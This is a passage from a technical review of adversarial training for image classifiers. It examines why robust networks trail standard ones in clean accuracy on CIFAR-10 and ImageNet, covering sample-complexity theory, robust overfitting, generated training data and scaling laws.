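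Peng and colleagues tested whether better designs also improve clean accuracy. They made networks deeper and narrower, made the early layers shrink the image later, and replaced the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth one. They also added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which strengthen or weaken each channel according to the activity of all the channels in a layer. The number of parameters stayed nearly the same.

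In twelve comparisons on CIFAR-10, covering several training methods, the new design raised robust accuracy by 1.75 points on average and clean accuracy by 0.44. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it added 3.51 points of robust accuracy and 0.08 of clean accuracy. With one million generated images, the redesigned WideResNet-28-10 matched the robustness of an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 (65.11% against 65.02%), but its clean accuracy was half a point lower.

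Design matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the same redesign barely changes clean accuracy. On ImageNet, it raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 63.87% to 70.17% and its robust accuracy from 34.96% to 44.14%. This halved the gap in clean accuracy to a standard ResNet-50, which reaches 76.52%, though some of the changes would probably improve a standard network too. The redesigned network, with 26 million parameters, also had higher clean and robust accuracy than an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with 127 million. The ResNet-50's gap on ImageNet therefore comes from its design as well as from training for robustness.

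### Is size enough when the data are fixed?

Recent results with transformers do not isolate the effect of size. The ViT-L/2 that Wu, Song and colleagues trained may have succeeded because of its design or the generated images it was trained on, as well as its size. *SORA* (2026) reports that small vision transformers generally do worse than ResNets under fast adversarial training on small datasets, so the architecture alone is unlikely to explain that success. Another robust transformer, XCiT-S12, has a clean accuracy of 90.06% in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), below that of the best robust WideResNets.

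The experiments of Gowal and colleagues show the effect of network size more clearly, because they trained the same set of WideResNets with and without 500,000 additional images. The WideResNet-46-20 reached 87.22% clean and 53.24% robust accuracy without the additional images, while the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 90.93% and 58.41% with them. The additional images raised the smaller network's clean accuracy by 6.1 points, more than twice the gain from enlarging it.

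Their best training recipe shows the same limit at larger sizes. When training only on CIFAR-10 images, moving from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 added 81 million parameters and raised robust accuracy from 56.86% to 57.20%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.64% to 85.29%. The scaling formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to networks with 6 to 316 million parameters also implies that even an infinitely large network would still have the loss that comes from limited data.

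## How much of the loss comes from too few training images?

Robust networks do much worse on new images than on their training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every attacked training image correctly. On test images, it classified only 47% correctly when they were attacked and about 87% when they were clean. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may have too few images to train a robust network. They also proved that, in a simple artificial dataset, robust classification needs far more examples than ordinary classification.

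### Why robust classifiers need more examples

In this dataset, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the d features follow a normal distribution whose mean is y times an unknown vector θ:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

The length of θ means that a typical feature has a mean of about +1 or −1, while the noise can be several times larger. A learner with a single labelled example can multiply its features by its label, use the result as weights, and predict the sign of the weighted sum. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier very probably has a clean error of at most 1%. For moderate ℓ∞ budgets, the number of examples needed for low robust error satisfies

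$$\frac{c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n_{\text{robust}}\;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

so with a fixed budget it grows roughly as √d. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier.

Suppose a classifier learns its weights from one example with 3,072 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 4. About 40% of the weights have the wrong sign, but the errors largely cancel. The weighted sum for a clean example averages about 3,070 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 910, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can shift them all in the harmful direction, so the shifts add up. They move the sum by half the total absolute value of the weights, about 5,050, and accuracy falls to about 2%. Most of that total absolute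 value comes from noise in the single training example. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved the lower limit for every algorithm by considering an attacker who sees the same training examples as the learner. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ, then subtracts it from examples of one class and adds it to examples of the other. With few examples, the estimate for every feature is small enough to fit within the budget. The two attacked classes then have the same distribution as far as the learner can tell, so it can do no better than guess. With more examples, the estimates grow until the attacker can no longer cancel them.

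This result explains low robust accuracy but not the clean-accuracy gap. In the numerical example, averaging more examples improves both clean and robust accuracy, with no trade-off between them.

The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's dataset, a classifier that rounds each feature can be robust after one example. Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed to train a robust network on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. When they trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, each dataset required many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

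### How correct examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show in two papers, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), that adding perturbed examples to the training set can raise clean error even when every added label is correct and a perfectly accurate, perfectly robust model exists.

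The 2020 paper illustrates this with a linear model of three features. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the training set contains only the example (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. Many sets of weights fit that example, and training selects the one with the smallest Euclidean length. This is a simplified version of large networks' tendency to find simple solutions.

1. Standard training gives the weights (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong and the other two are right.
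2. Adversarial training adds a perturbed example, (1, 1, 0). Its target under the true weights is also 1, so the perturbation has not changed the correct answer.
3. The shortest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The learner has improved the first weight, but it has also given weight to the second feature, which has no effect on the target.
4. The cost of each mistake depends on how much the feature varies in new data. If the first feature has an average square of 1 and the second has an average square of 10, the standard model's mean squared error is 1 × 1² = 1. The other model's is 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75.

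With θ₁ and θ₂ for the first two true weights, both non-negative and not both zero, and λ₁ and λ₂ for the features' average squares, the added example raises clean error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) \;>\; \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

Here the left side is 10 and the right side is 3. If the two features varied equally, the left side would be 1 and the added example would reduce the error. Raghunathan and colleagues proved more generally that added examples cannot raise clean error when all features are uncorrelated and vary equally. The harm comes from a mismatch between the training method's measure of simplicity and what matters in new data.

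More data can remove this harm. Suppose the training set also contains (0, 1, 0), with a target of 0. This fixes the second weight at zero, so the perturbed example forces the first weight to be 1. The perturbed example now lowers clean error, because adversarial training finds the true weights exactly, while standard training still gives (0, 0, 1) and an error of 1.

Their other example is a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the target equals the input. A few inputs are slightly larger than a whole number but keep its target, so 2.1 has a target of 2. The true function is therefore flat near each whole number and rises between them. The learner fits a smooth curve that bends as little as possible.

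If the training set contains only 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, standard training fits a straight line. The line makes small errors on rare inputs such as 2.1, but it correctly predicts 9 for an input of 9. Robust training requires the curve to be flat just after each training point. After the last point, the curve that bends least stays flat, so it predicts 4 for every larger input. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the robust model's clean error to the standard model's can grow without limit as the staircase gets longer.

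In the 2019 simulations, the robust curve generalised poorly with 40 training examples. With 25,000, the training set covered every step, and the robust curve had lower clean error than the standard one. When every input had the same target apart from noise, robust training helped at all sample sizes because it averaged out some of the noise. So in these examples, robustness needs extra data only when the robust function is more complicated than a good standard one.

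Both examples use simple regression models, so they show only that the mechanism is possible, but it matches the poor generalisation that Yang and colleagues measured in robust CIFAR-10 networks.

### Training on fractions of CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the idea by training a small WideResNet-40-2 on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with attack budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Every network classified all its clean training images correctly, and most of the adversarially trained ones also classified more than 98% of their attacked training images correctly. As the training set grew, the clean-accuracy gap shrank. The 2020 paper gives these results for the full training set, averaged over two runs:

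| Budget | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% | −0.48 |
| 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% | −1.94 |

In 2019, researchers extrapolated from this trend that more training data should eliminate the gap. This is a large extrapolation, because the largest training set had only 50,000 images and the perturbation budgets were at most half the usual 8/255. The 2020 paper used small budgets because the network was too small to fit attacked images at larger ones, so the experiment also provides little evidence about cases where capacity is limited.

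The same paper allows a rough test at 8/255 with a larger network, because it reports standard and adversarial training with and without 500,000 additional images. A standard network labelled these images, a method known as self-training.

| Training images | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 87.3% | −7.9 |
| The same plus 500,000 others | 96.4% | 91.8% | −4.6 |

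Training both the standard and robust networks on eleven times as many images removed about two-fifths of the gap. Training both is a better comparison than giving the extra images only to the robust network, because the standard one also improved. If each further elevenfold increase shrank the gap by the same fraction, reaching one point would take roughly 500 million images. But a curve that levels off at three points would fit these two measurements just as well.

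The extra images may not account for the whole improvement. The network with 91.8% clean accuracy was trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained their 87.3% network only on attacked ones. In a smaller network, Tsipras and colleagues found that switching from attacked images alone to an equal mixture at 8/255 raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. Mixing could therefore explain some of the gain in clean accuracy, but not the accompanying rise in robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%.

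Raghunathan and colleagues were more cautious in 2020 and left open whether enough unlabelled data could eliminate the gap completely. Their argument for expecting it to close assumes that perturbations never change the correct label. That assumption is reasonable for perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255, but at 8/255 the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images in about 7% of the test set.

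### When training sets are very small

Tsipras and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST and less clearly on CIFAR-10. As they added images, the benefit disappeared and the robust networks fell behind the standard ones. They explained the benefit as a form of data augmentation, in which the network learns from perturbed images to ignore small changes. This helps when it has too few images to learn to do so without them.

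The two sets of results are compatible if the gap first widens and then narrows as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that, with only 100 CIFAR-10 training images, the robust network could be slightly more accurate on clean images than the standard one. It had lost this advantage by 1,250 images, and the gap narrowed as more images were added. The training set size at which the gap is largest probably depends on the network and the perturbation budget, so it may differ between studies.

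Tsipras and colleagues reported that adversarial training on the full MNIST dataset lowered clean accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37% for a perturbation budget of 0.3, but Raghunathan and colleagues attributed this drop to incomplete training. When they chose the network's starting weights differently, adversarial training converged faster and clean accuracy did not fall. The MNIST gap therefore seems to have come from optimisation, and neither a shortage of data nor the loss of useful features is needed to explain it.

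Small training sets can also make adversarial training much worse. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies attacks that weaken the feature that defines the class. In its artificial dataset, one feature is +6 or −6 depending on the label, and thousands of others are noise. The classifier separates the training examples with the widest possible margin. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 has the same effect as shrinking the useful feature to ±1.5 in the training data, so the classifier relies more on noise that happens to separate the few examples it has.

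With 10,000 features and 50 training examples, their formula shows that switching from standard to adversarial training raises clean error from about 0.5% to 26% and robust error from about 26% to 44%. With 1,000 examples, clean error after adversarial training falls well below 1%. A perfect robust classifier exists in both cases, because the useful feature always keeps its sign.

Clarysse and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10 with attacks that cover a 2 × 2 block of pixels. Adversarial training increased robust error when the training set was small and reduced it when the set was large. The result may not carry over to the usual ℓ∞ attacks, because those make small changes across the whole picture rather than hiding part of the object.

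### Can more data widen the gap?

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for some datasets, the gap keeps growing as training examples are added. In the proof, each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean is μ times the label. The classifier is a weighted sum of the features, with every weight between −1 and 1, and its loss falls linearly as the score for the correct class rises.

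Under these rules, the learner can treat each feature separately. It multiplies the feature by the label in every training example and takes the average, u. In standard training, the feature's weight is 1 if u is positive and −1 if u is negative. In adversarial training, the weight is the w that maximises wu − ε|w|, so the weight is zero whenever u is between −ε and ε. The table shows the average weight when the feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the values Chen and colleagues used in their illustration.

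| Training examples | Standard | Adversarial, budget 0.9 | Adversarial, budget 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The gap in clean loss is proportional to the difference between the standard and adversarial weights. With a budget of 0.9, slightly below the mean, the gap widens and then closes as training examples are added. Standard training needs only a few examples to learn the sign of the feature, but adversarial training needs many more to learn that the feature's mean exceeds the budget. With a budget of 1.1, above the mean, the gap only grows. A small training set sometimes makes the feature look stronger than it is, so the robust classifier uses it. With more data, the classifier learns that an attacker can always overcome the feature and stops using it.

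In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) examined the robust model's clean loss alone. They report that more data always helps against a weak attacker, temporarily hurts against one of intermediate strength, and eventually hurts against a strong one. The temporary harm does not follow from their definitions. When the budget is below the mean, the adversarial weight in the calculation above always moves towards 1 as data is added, so clean loss falls steadily. The gap in Chen and colleagues' theorem is also twice as large as the one calculated here. Both differences disappear if features whose average is within the budget receive a weight of the wrong sign, but a weight of zero gives a lower training loss. Neither difference changes the conclusion that the gap can grow without closing.

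In theory, unlimited data closes the gap only if every useful feature is stronger than the attacker's budget, and CIFAR-10 networks also use fragile features that don't meet this condition. But this loss function penalises a classifier for dropping any useful feature, even if the others are enough to get the answer right, so clean accuracy need not fall when the loss rises. Raghunathan and colleagues also object that the strong attacker can change the true answer. The theory therefore gives a reason to doubt a simple extrapolation of the CIFAR-10 gap to zero, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much of the gap would remain.

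### Training for too long

A limited training set also causes a problem late in training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 during PGD training at 8/255. They reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the training set. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This decline, called robust overfitting, also occurred on other datasets.

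| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

(The best figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the stopping point using the test images.)

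This rarely happens in standard training, and researchers usually train standard networks for as long as they can. Neither reducing the learning rate more gradually nor changing the network's size prevented the decline. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, hiding part of each training image and blending pairs of images, but none of these worked better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled images was a partial exception. Results varied widely from one training pass to the next, but the best networks were more robust than those produced by early stopping alone. This supports the view that the network has too few images.

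Early stopping alone also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. The reported robust accuracy of TRADES was 56.6%, which made ordinary PGD training look much worse, but PGD training reached 56.8% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its peak robust accuracy. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that this decline can in principle be avoided. If the data are good enough, the classes are well separated and the budget is suitable, some large networks fit the attacked training set almost perfectly and also do well on new attacked examples. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that ordinary training would find them.

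Robust overfitting explains little of the clean-accuracy gap. Clean accuracy usually stays level or rises slightly while robust accuracy declines, so stopping at the robust peak often means slightly lower clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues' network had only 47% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was about 87%, similar to that of much more robust networks trained on the same images. If two robust networks differ slightly in clean accuracy, the only reason may be that one trained for longer, so a fair comparison has to include robust accuracy too.

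## What have extra images and more computation achieved?

Between 2017 and 2025, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 75%, and the clean accuracy of the networks that set those records rose from 87% to almost 96%. Most of the gain in clean accuracy came from training on images beyond CIFAR-10's own 50,000. Among RobustBench networks with at least 50% robust accuracy, the highest clean accuracy without additional images is still 88.71%. Researchers first took additional images from the web, then produced them with generative models, and later used much more computation to train on hundreds of millions of them.

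### Web images labelled by a standard network

Images from the web have no CIFAR-10 labels, so Carmon and colleagues (2019) used a two-step method called robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10 and use it to label the additional images.
2. Adversarially train a second network on the CIFAR-10 images and the newly labelled ones together.

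Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that also supplied CIFAR-10's pictures. The first network, which labels the extra pictures, has no robustness and doesn't need any, because nobody attacks the pictures before it labels them. Their WideResNet-28-10 has 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

Raghunathan and colleagues added the same images to TRADES training, which raised clean accuracy from 84.0% to 89.7% and robust accuracy, under a 20-step PGD attack, from 55.4% to 63.1%. The clean-accuracy gap between these networks and standard networks trained on the same data narrowed from 11.2 to 6.7 points, a reduction of about two-fifths, the same proportion as with ordinary adversarial training.

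The labels for the extra images also matter. One variant didn't use them and only penalised the network for changing its predictions on those images under attack. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of TRADES with no extra images.

Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression with noiseless targets and unlimited unlabelled data. The robust model's clean error is then never higher than that of the standard model that supplied the labels, and attacks do not raise the robust model's error. In their three-feature example of the trade-off, the true weights are (1, 0, 1). Standard training leaves the first two weights at zero. Adversarial training requires them to add up to 1 and sets each to 0.5, which raises the clean error from 1 to 2.75.

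Robust self-training has to meet the same requirement. Among the weights that do, it chooses those whose predictions on unlabelled data are closest to the standard model's. The second feature varies much more than the first, so giving it weight would change those predictions a lot. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), with a clean error of only 0.09. Even though an imperfect model labelled the extra data, the learner can use them to identify which mistakes would greatly increase the error. On CIFAR-10, where networks are not linear and the additional images are limited, a gap of several points remained.

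### How generative models make training images

Suitable web images are limited, but a generative model can produce as many images as computing time allows. Diffusion models have worked best for this purpose. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to real images. It then generates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at each step. Many diffusion models take the class as an input, so every image comes with a label. Otherwise, a standard classifier can label the images, as in robust self-training.

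The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the features that a standard image classifier computes for real and for generated pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, r stands for real and g for generated. A lower value is better, and zero means that the means and covariances match exactly. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the quality by changing the number of steps. A diffusion model called EDM had an FID of 35.54 with five steps, 6.79 with seven and 1.82 with twenty. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that diffusion models have overtaken older generators in quality, but that their pictures still differ from real ones enough to limit their value for training.

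The image generators used to set the CIFAR-10 records were trained only on CIFAR-10's training set, so RobustBench does not count their images as extra data. These images add little information about cats or trucks to what the original 50,000 contain, but they give the classifier an almost endless supply of new examples, too many to memorise.

Wu and colleagues measured how much generated images help by training a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, on different mixtures of real images and 50 million generated ones.

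| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Replacing all the real images with generated ones raised clean accuracy by more than 17 points. The benefit is probably smaller for convolutional networks, which overfit less on small datasets, but they can also be trained well without real images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet on 300 million generated images alone, and it reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy.

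### More images or better ones?

In three papers, researchers trained the same two WideResNet architectures on generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues used one million images in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues used 100 million in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Wang and colleagues used better images from EDM, a diffusion model, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The accuracies are from RobustBench.

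| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million, 2021 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million, 2021 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million, 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million, 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

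Using a hundred times as many images added about two points of robust accuracy and only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. The 2023 images, although fewer, added more than four points of clean accuracy and about four of robust accuracy. Other training details also changed between the papers, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

A comparison with web images supports this. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-70-16 with additional real images, which reached 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy. The network trained on 100 million generated images was almost as robust, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Mediocre images may be good enough to train a network to ignore small perturbations while misrepresenting what the classes look like.

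By 2023, the advantage of web images had disappeared. Bunzel calculates that the four robust models published that year averaged 93.16% clean accuracy, the highest of any year. All four used between 10 and 50 million generated images.

### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks to find out how far this approach could go. They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it:

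$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-r}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{q}$$

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as images are added. The third term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality. A higher FID, which means poorer images, raises the third term and lowers the second, so adding more images reduces the loss by less.

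The researchers fitted the formula as follows.

1. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images from their best generator, which had an FID of 1.65. These 40 runs used almost every image only once, so D counts distinct images.
2. They attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and measured each network's loss.
3. They chose A, B, E, a and b to bring the logarithm of the predicted loss as close as possible to that of the measured loss. They left out small networks trained on more than 10 million images, 12 of the 40 runs, because these networks could not make full use of so much data.
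4. They kept those five constants fixed and chose q and r using images with FIDs of 6.79, 2.48 and 1.82.
5. They checked the predictions on two more sets of images, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76.

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, a = 0.24, b = 0.23, r = 0.28 and q = 0.16. Putting the omitted runs back changed them only slightly. The formula predicted the loss well for both held-out sets, but it was a poor fit for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54. The researchers built a more complicated formula that covered those too.

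The loss in these formulas is the TRADES loss with β = 5, which combines errors on clean images with changes in prediction under attack. A fall in L could come from either part. Bartoldson and colleagues converted it to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

They fitted no such line for clean accuracy, so their scaling laws cannot predict whether the clean-accuracy gap will close.

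### The record WideResNets

The formula can also show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted computation in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and training takes about 7,822 × N × D of these. The factor is large because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image, and because each adversarial training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes.

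With good images, the best use of additional computation is to increase the network's size and the number of images at nearly the same rate. With a hundred times more computation, the best network is about nine times larger and is trained on about eleven times as many images. With poor images, it is better to use a larger share of the computation to enlarge the network.

By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023 was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same computation to train a smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8 (79 million weights instead of 267 million), on more images. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher, at 71.59%, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.11% compared with 93.25%.

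The largest network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million weights and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Training it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly seven times as many as training the 2023 network. RobustBench lists 300 million generated images for it, while they report training it on 500 million samples. Both figures are correct, because three generators produced 100 million different images each, and training went through two of these sets about one and a half times and the third about twice.

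The 500 million includes one real CIFAR-10 picture for every seven generated ones, so the network saw each of the 50,000 real pictures about 1,250 times.

### Where the gains would stop

For the WideResNet-94-16, with D = 500 million and an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the formula are about 0.06, 0.075 and 0.56. The total of 0.695 corresponds to a robust accuracy of 73.7%, almost exactly what AutoAttack measured. (The agreement is slightly flattering, because the formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which tends to be about a point higher.)

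The first two terms are already small, so an infinitely large network with unlimited images of this quality would reach only about 84%. Perfect images, with an FID of zero, would lower the last term to 0.48 and raise the limit to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues report this plateau of about 90%, which is close to their estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images.

The agreement with human accuracy is less precise than it looks. Their more complicated formula has a final term of 0.52 for perfect images, which corresponds to about 87% on the same line. Both figures also come from extending the line far beyond the losses of any network they trained. Because the third term is a mixed loss, it does not set a limit on clean accuracy.

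Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their record model, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. But with the published constants, the formula gives about 89% robust accuracy at that point and never quite reaches their human estimate of 90.46%, so 10³⁰ is best read as the point where the curve comes close to human performance.

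These limits apply to WideResNets trained with this recipe. The ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues reached higher clean and robust accuracy than the WideResNet-94-16, although it has fewer weights and was trained on 50 million distinct generated images instead of 300 million, from a slightly worse generator. Its final training run went through about 500 million images, counting repeats, which at the reported speed takes nearly two days on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors.

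The transformer also needed a suitable optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. ViT-B/2 reached 75.06% clean accuracy with the optimiser Wang and colleagues used for their WideResNets, and 94.35% with a newer one called Lion. Lion made almost no difference to a WideResNet-28-10.

### Progress from 2017 to 2026

The table lists the main advances in robust accuracy up to 2025, plus a 2026 result achieved without extra images. All the networks were tested with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

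| Year | Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 from the web | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 from the web | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | From the web | 92.23% | 66.56% |
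| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| 2026 | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 85.92% | 54.56% |

The 2026 figures come from *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, in which Luo, Zhang and colleagues tried to make networks rely less on misleading backgrounds. When they added the 500,000 web images of Carmon and colleagues, their WideResNet-28-10 reached 57.55% robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues had reached 59.53% with the same design and images seven years earlier.

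Ordinary adversarial training has not become more accurate on clean images either. *ExGrad* (2026) reports 85.74% clean and 51.84% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 alone. The 2017 network of the same design is less robust but 1.4 points more accurate on clean images.

Some current research uses the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers on the images generated by Wang and colleagues and encourages the classifiers' features to resemble those of the diffusion model.

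### Has recent scale bought mainly robustness?

For WideResNets, the additional computation mainly improved robustness. Between the 2023 network of Wang and colleagues and the 2024 record, clean accuracy rose by 0.43 points and robust accuracy by 3.02. Clean accuracy had less room to improve because it was already high, but robust errors also fell by a larger proportion, 10% compared with 6% for clean errors.

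Training the transformer ViT-L/2 five times longer on the same images raised clean accuracy from 94.75% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 72.17% to 74.97%. Robust accuracy again gained more percentage points, but this time clean errors fell by a larger share, 19% compared with 10% for robust errors.

Part of the difference comes from the training objective. The record-setting WideResNets were trained with TRADES at β = 5, while Wu and colleagues used β = 3, which puts less emphasis on robustness. With β = 5, their ViT-B/2 reached 93.39% clean and 70.98% robust accuracy, barely better than the WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained on the same generated images. With β = 3, it reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy.

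Clean accuracy rose only slightly between 2023 and 2024, partly because researchers were trying to improve robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues chose their learning rates and batch sizes by accuracy under attack. They did not test how much clean accuracy they could have achieved with the same computation if they had aimed for it.

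## How does the training objective trade clean accuracy for robustness?

Researchers can trade robustness for clean accuracy by changing only the training objective. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with seven versions of adversarial training. Clean accuracy ranged from 80.51% to 88.21%, a spread of almost eight points, and robust accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 48.53% to 52.76%. All seven versions fell well short of the 96% clean accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10.

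### Two kinds of robust error

A network makes a robust error on an image if any permitted change leads it to a wrong answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided these errors into two groups. Either the network already gets the unmodified image wrong, or it gets the image right but has a decision boundary so close that the attacker can push the image across it. No image belongs to both groups, so

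$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

where the boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary.

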